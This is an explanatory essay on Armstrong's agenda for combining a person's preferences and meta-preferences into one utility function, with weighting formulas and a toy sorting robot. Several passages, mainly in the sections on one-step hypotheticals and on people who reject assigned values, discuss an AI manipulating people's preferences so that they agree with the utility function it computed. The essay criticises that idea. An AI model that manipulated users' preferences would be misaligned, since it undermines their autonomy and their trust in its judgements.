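# Meta-preferences in Stuart Armstrong's synthesis of human values

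## The research agenda and what it counts as a meta-preference

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who fears flying and wishes they didn't has one, as does someone who wants to care more about other people. In June 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda in which such preferences play a large role. The agenda concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Armstrong was looking for a procedure that combines one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of affairs a number, with higher numbers for better states. An AI could then adopt that function as its goal. He calls the procedure synthesis and writes U_H for the utility function it produces for a human H at or around a given moment.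 He sets aside the separate question of how to combine different people's utility functions.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong places his agenda in the family of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and infers the goal that would explain it. This is the AI counterpart of a 1938 proposal by the economist Paul Samuelson to define preference by choice alone, with no mention of mental states. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Armstrong starts from a reason to think that plain inverse reinforcement learning cannot work.

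Suppose a person's behaviour π comes from a planner p, a process that turns goals into actions, applied to a reward function R, so that π = p(R). Let a second planner q treat every goal as its opposite, so that q(R) = p(−R). Then q(−R) = p(R) = π. A person who wants R and pursues it tolerably well therefore behaves, in every situation, exactly like a person who wants the reverse of R and is perversely bad at getting it. Neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations can separate the two, since the perverse explanation adds only a couple of minus signs. A third explanation is that the person never errs, because their reward function gives the highest reward to whatever they do.

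Armstrong co-wrote the paper behind this claim, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he summed up its result by saying that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions about rationality, or rationality without assumptions about preferences.

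People can understand each other because they share these assumptions. Almost everyone agrees that letting an arbitrary first number influence an estimate is a bias rather than a preference, and that drunk people are less rational than sober ones. Armstrong gives these examples in the discussion under an earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. An AI needs such assumptions too, and he thinks designers will have to build them in deliberately, though he later conceded to a critic that ordinary machine learning might pick up a human-like sense of other minds given the right training data.

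### Partial preferences

Armstrong assumes that preferences lie in people's mental models. For example, someone going to the cinema might want a friend to come along. Their model of the situation contains little besides the film, themselves and the friend, who is either present or absent. Almost anything else in the universe could change without affecting the judgement. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, meaning one that compares situations along one dimension and holds the rest fixed. His other examples include "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and "this is much worse if there are witnesses around".

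On this view, a person's preference is what they privately think of as better, which may differ from what they say or do. Armstrong argues that people who lie about what they want usually know they are lying, because their words differ from what they are modelling.

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong gives a formal version, using gossip as the example. A person's model contains variables, such as who is sleeping with whom and who believes what about it. Fixing some variables and leaving the others open picks out a set of states S. The person then makes a judgement J(S, S′) comparing two such sets. For example, someone who values honesty might judge an affair to be worse if a friend has a false belief about it. The sign of J gives the direction of the preference, and its size gives the weight, which is how strongly the preference will count in the synthesis. Armstrong admits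 that weight is difficult to define, though it helps a little that only weights relative to other preferences matter. He kept revising the formalism. In *Toy model piece #4*, a partial preference ranks possible worlds in chains, and he can define relative utility unambiguously only between worlds in the same chain.

Mental models are facts about what happens inside a brain, so the proof about behaviour does not apply to them. Armstrong acknowledges that calling them preferences is a choice which "the universe does not compel us" to make. The drawback is that a person or machine has to read them. He suggests an empirical test for what a mental symbol stands for. If a pattern of neural firing supposedly means "hunger", it should predict that the person is about to eat; if it predicts something else, the interpretation is wrong. A critical reply, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research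 Agenda v0.9"*, asks how much of the difficulty lies in this step, since extracting the model behind a preference may already require an AI that understands people in general. Armstrong largely agrees about where the difficulty lies, as he considers the synthesis fairly doable and identifying partial preferences the tricky part.

### One-step hypotheticals

At any moment a person has very few preferences in mind. Someone explaining an idea is not thinking about politics, personal safety or music, though a question would bring any of these to mind at once. So Armstrong counts the preferences that a person would form in response to a short prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. The person only has to think about the prompt, not answer it. He calls these prompts one-step hypotheticals. Nobody could try them all on a real person, so the AI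 has to estimate the reactions.

Armstrong allows strange prompts, such as the trolley problem or whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. But the prompts may not lead the person far from their present state of mind, because people will endorse almost anything after enough pushing. Sometimes a change of wording is enough. In one of his examples, a person who has never thought about liposuction may oppose it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by...", and favour it if it begins "efficient people can optimise by...". The problem grows with a longer chain of events. In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, he considers what someone would want if they were poor, and notes that the answer could depend on whether they became poor through medical bankruptcy, alcoholism or a bad investment. An AI that chose the path could therefore choose the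 preference it then set out to satisfy.

Short prompts reduce this danger but do not make the answers consistent. When a reader asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up new ones, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects contradictions and thinks that which phrasings produce which answers is informative.

He also gives less weight to reactions about extreme situations, such as a world of conscious plants, because the features that people's concepts group together may no longer occur together there. "Natural" is a milder example, since things described that way in ordinary life also tend to be "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", but might not be in a sufficiently altered world. He later studied this problem in its own right under the name "model splintering", as he explains in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart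 Armstrong* (2022).

### Why a utility function, and why only an adequate one

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are far from being a utility function, but he wants to construct one because it would be stable. A diner might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, but also prefer the mousse to the maple pie. Real people notice that they are going in a circle and stop, so what they end up eating depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects similar pressures to push people towards consistency as they gain more control over their own minds, and he would rather choose the consistent version carefully than leave it to drift. In the comments on *A theory of human values*, the March 2019 forerunner of the agenda, he adds that utility functions are also easier to extend to new situations.

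Lucas Perry, who interviewed Armstrong for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that someone might have a meta-preference for letting the order of events shape their choices. Armstrong replied that a utility function can represent even that, if it takes the person's history as an input. The reply is correct, but it makes utility functions so flexible that choosing to use one settles very little about how the resulting agent will act. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the more serious difficulty that some human values may be incommensurable, with no common scale between them. If so, no fact about the person would fix the weights that the synthesis needs. Armstrong does acknowledge that constructing the utility function may lose something in practice.

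Armstrong accepts this kind of imperfection because he wants an adequate synthesis rather than an elegant one. He complains that elegant theories of value either cover everything by ignoring most of what people care about, as hedonic utilitarianism does by counting only pleasure and pain, or analyse a small part of the subject very thoroughly, as the literature on trolley problems does. An adequate synthesis avoids disaster and respects the person's strong preferences. It needn't be the best one, and Armstrong doubts that a best one exists.

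Suppose a person is torn about equally between maximising total wellbeing and maximising average wellbeing. The synthesis might split the weight 45 to 55 or 55 to 45, and a powerful AI would build very different worlds from the two. Armstrong expects that if the person would have accepted an even split, they will also accept either of these, once all their other preferences are included. He thinks the whole approach has failed if a small change in the procedure leads to catastrophe. He offers no proof that it won't, and wants experiments in toy environments to test this.

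Armstrong gave at least a 10% chance that this route could lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods. The gap makes sense because, in his view, those methods also depend on human preferences. For example, designers who only want an AI to have a low impact on the world still have to tell it that a nuclear war is a large impact and that switching on an orange light is a small one. That distinction comes from people's preferences rather than from physics, since both events have effects across the universe. Even people who agree on little else would draw it in the same place.

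### What counts as a meta-preference

Meta-preferences exist in mental models, just as other preferences do. Armstrong's usual examples are "I want to be more generous" and "I want to have consistent preferences". Object-level preferences, by contrast, are about the world or oneself. "I want to be thin" and "I want to be fat" are opposed object-level preferences, while "I don't want to care about my weight" is a meta-preference against caring about weight at all.

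Armstrong uses several kinds of fear as examples. People instinctively fear touching fire and don't want to lose that fear, while some people who fear flying would gladly be rid of it. Amusement park rides fall somewhere in between, since hardly anyone wants to be too frightened to get on or to feel nothing on the ride.

Ordinary deliberation is also full of meta-preferences. Armstrong asks whether ten firefighters should have entered the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, at a 10% risk that all of them would die, and then labels the steps in his own reasoning. Valuing medieval artefacts is a partial preference. Reminding himself to beware of status quo bias is a meta-preference, and so is his decision to treat the gamble as equivalent to one certain death. He concludes that his final verdict combines several preferences through a way of reasoning that is itself a meta-preference.

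The agenda sorts preferences into six types:

- preferences about the world, such as wanting some human being or other to understand black holes;
- identity preferences, about what kind of person to be, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself;
- meta-preferences about other preferences, such as wanting to be more generous;
- synthesis meta-preferences, about how the combining should work, such as giving simple preferences extra weight;
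- self-referential meta-preferences that undermine themselves, such as "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself simple;
- global meta-preferences, about the synthesis as a whole or its outcome, such as wanting it to leave room for moral growth.

Armstrong builds U_H without global or self-undermining meta-preferences. The global ones help in designing and checking the procedure, and he leaves the self-undermining ones as an open problem.

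The border between identity preferences and meta-preferences is blurry. "I want to be more generous" describes a kind of person, and Armstrong remarks that people often phrase their meta-preferences this way. In *A theory of human values* he proposes converting some odd cases, such as preferences over one's own beliefs, into identity preferences. The classification matters because an identity preference is combined with the person's other preferences, whereas a meta-preference can change how much those other preferences weigh.

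### Conditional meta-preferences

Armstrong generally thinks of meta-preferences as conditional, and he wrote a short post to say so after some readers took him to mean the opposite. For example, people want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, and to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. Less flatteringly, a person may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but drop it once most of their friends have. Whether to call a preference conditional can be a matter of choice, since "I love chocolate" means much the same as "I love delicious things" combined with the discovery that chocolate is delicious.

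A meta-preference with a condition can let in what the one-step rule keeps out. Suppose someone sincerely thinks "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it". A brief question is enough to bring that thought to mind, so it qualifies. But to act on it, the AI has to work out which long theories would convince this person, and the rule exists to exclude that sort of input. Accepting this one innocent-looking meta-preference would in practice remove the restriction.

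Armstrong's remedy is to accept a conditional preference or meta-preference only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, can meet its condition. He would also give more weight to conditions that fit a consistent story about who the person is or wants to be, and less to ad hoc ones, using machine learning to judge the fit. He suggests that the meta-preference about long theories might cancel itself out anyway, because so many incompatible theories can be made to sound convincing. That seems optimistic if an AI decides which theory the person hears first. The restriction to short streams of information also disadvantages reflective people, whose wish to follow an argument wherever it leads may be among their strongest.

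Many everyday conditions pass easily. For example, wanting to eat something different from what one has eaten so far this week depends on a few facts about recent meals. Armstrong notes in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* that a single moment can still mislead: a person who wants apples today may wrongly predict that they will want apples tomorrow, when they will want oranges. A one-step hypothetical would record this mistake. One can avoid it by assessing preferences over a longer period, or by using a meta-preference the person may already have today, to be free to follow different tastes at different times.

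## How meta-preferences change the result

The AI gets a very large number of small comparisons from short imagined questions, and many of these comparisons conflict. Armstrong's synthesis turns them into U_H in a fixed sequence of steps. The AI groups these partial preferences, extends them to new situations, weights them and adds them up. It then combines the meta-preferences by the same method, uses the result to raise or lower the weights on the partial preferences, and adds them up again.

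### Grouping and adding

A partial preference covers only what is in the person's mental model, so the AI has to generalise it. For example, someone who avoids an alley for fear of being mugged has judged only that alley. The AI might combine this judgement with similar ones and generalise them into a dislike of pain, violence and theft that applies in any possible world, though this would still leave out everything else the person cares about. Without this step, a utility function could agree with every judgement the person has made and be useless in any other situation.

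Armstrong wrote in the agenda that standard machine learning should already be able to generalise preferences. A commenter objected that to generalise a preference for positive conscious experiences, the AI would have to know which physical systems have them. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't do this yet, and placed the problem in the earlier step of working out what a person's concepts refer to.

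Meta-preferences can matter even at this stage. If someone would like to be free of bias, and that wish has enough weight, the AI could use the person's own idea of what a bias is to identify which of their other preferences are biases.

Armstrong then combines the preferences in a weighted sum, which he expects to produce compromises because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. In his example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

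Summing preferences requires a common scale because, as Armstrong notes in *Synthesising divergent preferences*, even a slight preference can outweigh all the others if the quantity it concerns varies enormously. He therefore scales each preference by the gap between the best and worst results the person could achieve for it. A commenter objected that two people with identical values would then get different utility functions if one was more capable. Armstrong accepted that the gap becomes huge for someone about to program a powerful AI, and defended the method only as better than the alternatives he knew.

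### Raising and lowering weights

The agenda does not fix a formula for the effect of a meta-preference, but *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* contains one. Each meta-preference has a weight m and an endorsement e of each preference below it, running from −1 for full disapproval to +1 for full approval. If the lower preference starts with weight w, its new weight is

max(0, w + e × m).

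When several meta-preferences apply to the same preference, their effects add up. The agenda also arranges meta-preferences in order, so that each refers only to those below it.

In an invented example, a person's liking for bacon has weight 6 and their wish to be slim has weight 4, so bacon wins. They also have a meta-preference of weight 3 against short-term pleasures, which counts fully against bacon. That cuts bacon to 3, so slimness wins. If the meta-preference counted only half as much against bacon (e = −0.5), bacon would fall to 4.5 and still win. Now suppose the same person is in love, with a weight of 20, and the meta-preference counts fully against love too, as another short-term pleasure. Love drops to 17 and remains by far the strongest preference.

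So a meta-preference does not override other preferences just because it is about them. Armstrong's example is a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour, which need not overrule a strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy. In an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he always gave higher-order preferences precedence because he did not see how to weigh them against lower-order ones. He already saw that this could go wrong, since a desire to stop procrastinating is good, but not if it makes the person less imaginative. He could deal with this only by supposing a third-order preference for imagination that overruled part of the second-order one. With weights, the person's ordinary liking for imagination can counterbalance the desire to stop procrastinating.

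The formula includes the zero because disapproving of a desire is different from wanting its opposite. Suppose the person who wants to be slim also has a meta-preference of weight 10 against caring about their body weight at all. Without the zero, the weight of the preference for slimness would go from 4 to −6, and an AI that maximised the result would try to make them fat. The zero removes the preference instead, so the AI has no reason to change their body weight in either direction.

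### A robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

Armstrong worked through the whole procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019). A conveyor belt brings blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") into a room with a robot and some bins, then carries them out unless the robot picks them up. Armstrong wanted to use a real machine learning agent with overlapping and slightly contradictory preferences, but found none that was transparent enough, so he made up the robot and its preferences and did the calculations by hand. He assumed, without training a system, that machine learning would correctly group the robot's answers and ignore the noise in them.

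The robot's answers vary with the phrasing of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation. The table gives the average weights before and after applying the two ordinary meta-preferences.

| Preference | Rubes before | Rubes after | Bleggs before | Bleggs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
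| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not moving further along the belt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These weights are not quite consistent. If the floor counts as zero, a weight of 20 between the two bins implies that a rube is worth 10 in the right bin and −10 in the wrong one, while the comparisons with the floor imply 12 and −12. In *Toy model piece 5*, Armstrong explains that adding up weighted preferences gives bad results in such cases, so he replaced the sum with a formula that finds the best overall fit. His figures match the utilities that minimise the total of w(g − w)², where w is the weight of a comparison and g is the gap in utility between the two situations. The best fit is 10.46 for rubes, between 10 and 12, and 8.60 for bleggs.

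The results for the belt are stranger. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else, so the method can't connect the two cases and sets their average utilities equal. This gives a blegg that has just arrived on the belt positive utility simply for being there. Armstrong says the common-sense utility would start at 0 and fall to −4 as the blegg leaves the room.

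Armstrong then adds two meta-preferences. The first, with weight 1, is that preferences about rubes and bleggs should be symmetric. It moves each weight by 1 towards its counterpart, which narrows the gaps from 3 to 1. A weight of 1.5 would have closed them. The second, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It removes both belt preferences, along with their odd utilities. Some of those utilities were larger than 2 (the robot lost 4.44 whenever a rube left the room on the belt), but a meta-preference acts on the weights of the preferences below it, and the belt preferences had weights of only 2 and 1. With the new weights, the same rule gives 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs.

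The exercise was useful to Armstrong partly because it made him suspect that there is a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. But it shows only that the steps fit together when someone has already written down and weighted the agent's preferences.

### Meta-preferences about the method

A synthesis meta-preference changes how preferences are combined. For example, a philosopher might want higher-order meta-preferences to count for more, or rational argument to settle conflicts between lower-order preferences. Armstrong first combines such meta-preferences by the standard method, then uses the result to modify that method for all lower-order preferences.

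The robot also has a meta-preference for reducing the weight of each preference by its standard deviation before combining them. Its less certain preferences then count for less, and the utilities become 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs. This penalises answers that vary with the phrasing, but not errors the robot makes every time. A commenter raised a problem of this kind about people, who struggle to use a consistent scale for values that differ by several orders of magnitude and may not realise it.

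Armstrong takes a weighted average of the original and modified utility functions. The modified one gets the weight of the synthesis meta-preference, and the original gets a weight d, which is part of the standard method. If the two weights were equal, the average would be 9.42 for rubes and 8.81 for bleggs.

Ordinary meta-preferences don't need a parameter like d, because only their weight relative to the person's other preferences matters. But a preference about the synthesis method has to be weighed against the method itself, and nothing in the person's mind determines how much the designers' method should weigh, so the designers have to choose that weight, d. If d is very small, a passing opinion about how to combine preferences could replace the whole procedure, and if it is very large, a philosopher's lifelong conviction would change almost nothing. Armstrong wants strong synthesis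 meta-preferences to produce a completely different process and weak ones to make small changes, and he admits that the cutoff between the two is somewhat arbitrary.

Armstrong does not think that adding higher levels of meta-preferences changes the result much. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he doubts that many people have strong intuitions about how to settle a conflict between different methods of synthesis. If someone does, he would bet that they mostly want to benefit some particular object-level value.

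Armstrong allows synthesis meta-preferences about the procedure but not about the final form of U_H. For example, he accepts "Simple preferences should be given extra weight" but not "U_H should be simple". The AI can apply the first by adjusting each preference's weight according to its simplicity. To apply the second, it would already need to know U_H, which depends partly on how much weight that meta-preference gets. The second could also justify discarding nearly everything the person cares about, since a utility function with a single goal is very simple.

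*Synthesising divergent preferences* gives an example of how a preference for simplicity can influence the result without determining it. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought hard about population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different numbers of people. They vaguely favour maximising total wellbeing, have some egalitarian preferences, and remember many good and bad cases from history and fiction. They also have a meta-preference for simple models. The AI predicts that they would accept the logic of the mere addition argument but dislike its conclusion. The argument starts from the seemingly harmless idea that adding people with lives worth living makes a world no worse, and ends with the "repugnant conclusion" that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one.

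Armstrong lets the person's preference for simplicity add weight to total wellbeing, because the argument supports that theory. But it adds only part of its own weight, because the argument does not persuade the person's egalitarian side. Equality and the remembered cases still count in the sum. An AI that maximised the result would aim for high total wellbeing and a good deal of equality, and would avoid worlds that sacrifice one completely for the other. Armstrong concedes that his choice of which arguments to present to the person, and when, was somewhat arbitrary. A different choice would have changed the meta-preference's effect.

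### Global meta-preferences as an outside check

The ordinary weights already give some protection against disaster. Suppose the AI extrapolates badly from someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth, and arrives at "kill everyone". The person's strong preference against killing everyone is part of the same sum and counts against that conclusion.

Armstrong still wants a check on the finished U_H, though he finds the idea puzzling. If U_H is by definition the synthesis of what a person wants, it is hard to see what standard could show it to be a disaster. He answers that some considerations, the global meta-preferences, do not fit the format of partial preferences. One is the fear of a siren world, which looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it but is terrible. Another comes from an argument that people lose little by having inconsistent preferences. If the argument is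 sound, U_H can safely follow a person's inconsistencies quite closely. Turning this into a synthesis meta-preference for following them closely would drop the condition that the argument is sound, which the synthesis has no good way of judging.

Armstrong suggests writing down a small number of such criteria and checking U_H against them, or having the AI do so as it works. A "Last Judge" might also review the outcome at the end, with the power to reject it. He warns against adding new preferences at this stage, since they belong in the synthesis itself.

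It also matters whose criteria are used. Most people have never thought about preference synthesis, so the designers will probably have to rely on their own judgement. Armstrong accepts this, but wants them to know when they are overriding the person whose preferences they are synthesising.

### What happens to unwanted preferences

The robot's belt preferences end up with no weight, which is odd because in *Synthesising divergent preferences* Armstrong describes himself as "very reluctant to throw a preference away completely" and would instead keep it in a very weakened form. He argues that a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, whereas most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple, and there is no clear line between good and bad simplicity. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he similarly says that once one gets into the habit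 of discarding preferences, it is hard to know where the process will end. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he uses the same reasoning against reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree, because a person could reach that state very easily by having hardly any preferences left.

Keeping every preference can also be dangerous. A commenter on *Synthesising divergent preferences* imagined a thousand weak preferences, each meant to range from 0 to 1, with one defined so badly that it reaches a million when the world is full of paperclips. Even without such an error, an AI maximising a plain sum may put nearly all its resources into whichever preference raises the total most efficiently. A slight preference for not wiping out beetles might then be met only by keeping a few beetles in a box. Armstrong agreed that keeping every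 preference isn't enough to make the result safe, and said that a soft minimum would work better than a sum. A soft minimum gives the most weight to the least satisfied preferences, so the AI can't make up for neglecting one by doing extremely well on another.

Armstrong later suggested using a soft minimum for identity preferences, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself, because they seem more fragile than preferences about the world. When a meta-preference disapproves of an ordinary preference, he is "very willing" to let that preference go to zero. For an identity preference, he suggests moving the point from which the AI measures the preference's satisfaction, so that it becomes less pressing without disappearing. So he has at least two policies for disapproved preferences, and the toy model uses the one that lets them go to zero.

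A small minimum weight would remove the contradiction, but subtraction has another problem: how much a meta-preference takes away depends on how finely the AI divides up the preferences. In the invented example, a cut of 3 reduces bacon from 6 to 3. If the AI had instead recorded the same liking as two preferences of weight 3, one for bacon at breakfast and one for bacon in sandwiches, a cut of 3 to each would remove both. Cutting every weight by the same proportion would avoid this, but strong preferences would lose the protection that subtraction gives them. Cutting by half, for example, would reduce the love of weight 20 to 10.

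In *Moral as a preference label*, Armstrong discusses giving extra weight to preferences that the person regards as moral. Many are borderline, such as the view that everyone should know their own history, and he says the synthesis must be robust enough that labelling one of these as moral or not makes little difference. By that standard, it should also make little difference whether bacon counts as one preference or two, but the subtraction rule is sensitive to that choice.

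### Are people any good at meta-reasoning?

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises a more basic objection, that people reason unreliably about how to combine preferences and often say things about it that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out. For a reader who doesn't already trust the AI, adding steps that rely on this reasoning is a reason to trust it less. The critic accepts that Armstrong's scheme needs such a step, but sees this as a flaw in the scheme. The scheme asks a person a long series of separate questions and then relies on the person's own principles to make the answers consistent, when the AI could get that consistency by building a single model of the person.

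Nobody answers this in the discussion under the post. The closest thing to a reply is Armstrong's response to a related worry from another critic, Wei Dai, that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong said he would give ordinary preferences more weight in those cases, which helps if somebody can tell which cases those are. The reweighting rule also limits the damage, since a foolish principle of weight 3 can lower any other preference's weight by at most 3. But a person answering a short question can agree to an abstract principle, even very firmly, without noticing what they would lose by it.

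The principle "Only the preferences involving the bins should matter" sounds sensible for a sorting robot, and it removed some utilities that made no sense. Later in *Full toy model for preference learning*, strange objects, some alive and some glowing, begin to arrive on the belt, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A cautious robot that still had its belt preferences might press it, because any of these objects could count as a rube, and the robot would lose 4.44 if a rube left the room. A robot that cares only about the bins has no reason to press the button, since it can ignore the objects and do just as well. Its meta-preference has removed its only motive for caution, an effect it could not have foreseen from the one-sentence principle alone.

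## Self-reference, regress and the defaults

In Armstrong's scheme, meta-preferences help determine how a person's other preferences combine. But meta-preferences conflict too, so something has to determine how they combine. If that is a further set of meta-preferences, the same question arises about those. The philosopher Gary Watson made a similar objection in 1975 to Harry Frankfurt's theory that people act freely when they act on desires they want to act on. Watson argued that a higher-order desire is still only a desire, so its level alone can't explain why it should override other desires.

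In practice, hardly anyone has preferences more than a few levels up, so an AI that has to act needs a rule for what to do when the person has no higher-level preferences.

### Where the regress stops

Armstrong stops the regress by ordering meta-preferences and fixing a starting method, the standard weighted sum. The AI starts at the highest level the person has and works "from the top down" (*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*), updating the procedure after each level.

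The starting method applies even to a meta-preference that rejects it. If a philosopher is convinced that adding up weighted preferences is a mistake, the AI still uses a weighted sum to decide how much this conviction counts, and only then changes the method for the lower levels. Armstrong wants a fixed method partly because people hold conflicting views of this kind. Someone might believe with equal strength that their moral system should be simple and that value is fragile and needs preserving, and neither belief can fairly decide between the two. A fixed method also stops a meta-preference from raising its own weight, and it guarantees an answer, which Armstrong called "a key thing" in the Future of Life Institute interview.

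Armstrong would let meta-preferences determine much more of their own synthesis if someone found a method that always finished and never inflated any preference through feedback.

His 2018 proposal, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, stops at a similar point. A person's values can support a rival method, but the AI uses the original method to calculate how much weight that support gets. Armstrong acknowledges this limit. The original method takes priority only because some method must come first, and his defence of it depends on his hope that other reasonable starting points would also give acceptable results.

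### Preferences that go round in a circle

An ordering doesn't help when two preferences refer to each other. Suppose someone believes they should be less hard on themselves (A) and should stop making excuses (B). A has a weight of 0.8, and its endorsement of B is −0.5 (partial disapproval). B has a weight of 0.5, and its endorsement of A is −1 (full disapproval), because by B's standard A is another excuse.

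The 2018 method puts the values in some order and adjusts them one at a time. The adjusted weight of a value v is

w′(v) = max(0, w(v) + the sum of w′(u) × e(u, v)),

where the sum covers every value u that comes earlier in the order, and e(u, v) is u's endorsement of v. Earlier values can affect later ones but not the reverse, so no single order contains a circle. The AI repeats the calculation for every possible order and takes the average.

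| | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| B first | 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.3 |

Averaging always produces an answer for a finite set of values, and nobody has to decide whether A or B is the higher principle. Armstrong knew of more sophisticated ways to handle circularity, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "eigenmorality", which defines moral people as those who cooperate with other moral people and uses linear algebra to solve the circular definition. Armstrong chose averaging because he only wanted something adequate, and he told readers who skipped the mathematics that it contained "no real insight".

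The averages are not quite consistent with each other. If A had a weight of 0.55, its disapproval would reduce B to 0.225, not 0.3. Weights of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B would be consistent, since each is what remains after the other's disapproval. But consistent weights do not always exist. If two preferences fully endorse each other, each increase in one raises the other, without limit, a loop that averaging avoids.

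The method still allows inflation, though. Take ten preferences of weight 1 that all fully endorse one another. In any order, the first keeps its weight of 1, the second gets 2, the third 4, and so on up to 512, for an average of about 102. The method therefore meets Armstrong's condition about finishing but not his condition about feedback. He sets each value's endorsement of itself to zero, but values in a group can still raise one another's weights. This would favour an ideology whose principles all support each other over love for a particular person, which may not endorse any other preference.

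Averaging also weakens disapproval that isn't circular. In the earlier example, a meta-preference of weight 3 cut a liking for bacon from 6 to 3, so the wish to be slim outweighed it. But in half of all orders, bacon comes before the meta-preference and keeps its full weight, so its average is 4.5 and it outweighs the wish to be slim. Using levels wherever they exist and averaging only within a circle would make more sense, though mutually supporting preferences would still inflate each other there.

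### Preferences about simplicity

"I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference. If the AI gives simple preferences extra weight because of it, it gains weight too, which can further increase the weight given to simplicity. "I want complexity in my values" is also a simple preference, so applying it reduces its own weight.

A preference that reinforces itself is more dangerous than one that weakens itself. Suppose a preference starts with weight 1 and subtracts its own final weight from itself. It can settle at 0.5, because 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it adds half its final weight to itself, it settles at 2, and if it adds nine tenths, it settles at 10. If it adds its full final weight, no finite weight works. A small change in how strongly a preference supports itself can therefore determine whether it is one consideration among many or outweighs everything else.

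Armstrong leaves such preferences out of U_H. He is less worried about those that formally contradict themselves, and expects some version of logical uncertainty to handle them. Logical uncertainty means assigning probabilities to logical claims before working out whether they are true.

Other preferences refer to the result of the synthesis. Armstrong has the impression that some people strongly prefer a theory that is 100% total utilitarianism to one that is 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. A weighted sum will nearly always be a mixture and so disappoint them. In a more ordinary case he gives, the AI predicts that a person will come to hold some value either very strongly or very weakly, with equal probability, and so gives it a weight halfway between. Whichever happens, the person will disagree with the AI. If they reasonably want to agree with the utility function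 the AI computes for them, the AI has a motive to manipulate them into holding the value at the strength it assigned.

### People who won't be told what they want

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says he expects many people to reject a set of values simply because an AI assigned it to them, almost regardless of what the values are. This is one of the two conceptual problems that worry him most, along with people's wish to keep improving morally. He calls this reluctance "a perfectly fine meta-preference", but he has no way to capture it within the synthesis, because it amounts to believing that the best synthesis process is "the one that wasn't used".

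In 2018 Armstrong was unsure how much it mattered if a person would object to any result the AI reached. He reasoned that if the person would object equally to every possible result, the AI may as well ignore the objection, and if they would object more to some results than to others, the AI can count this against those results. That works for choosing between utility functions, but a person who objects equally to all of them may be objecting to having one imposed at all, which comparing them doesn't address.

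In the agenda, Armstrong suggests that people may object to how they got the values rather than to the values themselves. If so, involving them would help. For example, the AI could construct a first version of U_H and refine it with them. He also suggests that designers who are confident that U_H is fairly safe might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it".

A reader asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong replied that people who are told their true preferences will insist that they are subtly different, and that the manipulation would compensate for these rebellious impulses. The reader preferred to let people change their U_H whenever they liked, since they might learn over time that being capricious with their AI did not serve them well. The reader added that people who discovered the manipulation might rebel more and trust the AI less.

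The reader has the stronger case. Most people prefer not to be manipulated, and a faithful U_H would include that preference. Armstrong also limits the AI to short questions so that it can't create the preferences it then satisfies. *Models of preferences in distant situations* suggests that people could agree to freeze their preferences under the partial guidance of an AI. This is easier to defend because they would at least have consented, although the same post warns that people can end up railing against what their past selves wanted.

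### Why the designers have to choose

Usually a person has no relevant meta-preference, so no paradox arises and the defaults apply. Armstrong designed the defaults around his own worry about oversimplifying people's values, and he intends strong meta-preferences to override them. He also tries to build in few distinctions. For instance, the procedure treats preferences about the world differently from identity preferences, but it separates moral from non-moral preferences only if the person does.

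Lucas Perry, the interviewer, asked whether such hand-made rules ignore computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods relying on computing power have generally beaten those relying on human ingenuity. Armstrong answered that researchers working on games or image recognition can check whether a rule improves the results. Nobody has a correct utility function to compare U_H with, so more data can't show how strongly the procedure should favour simplicity.

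### Avoiding morally unfamiliar situations

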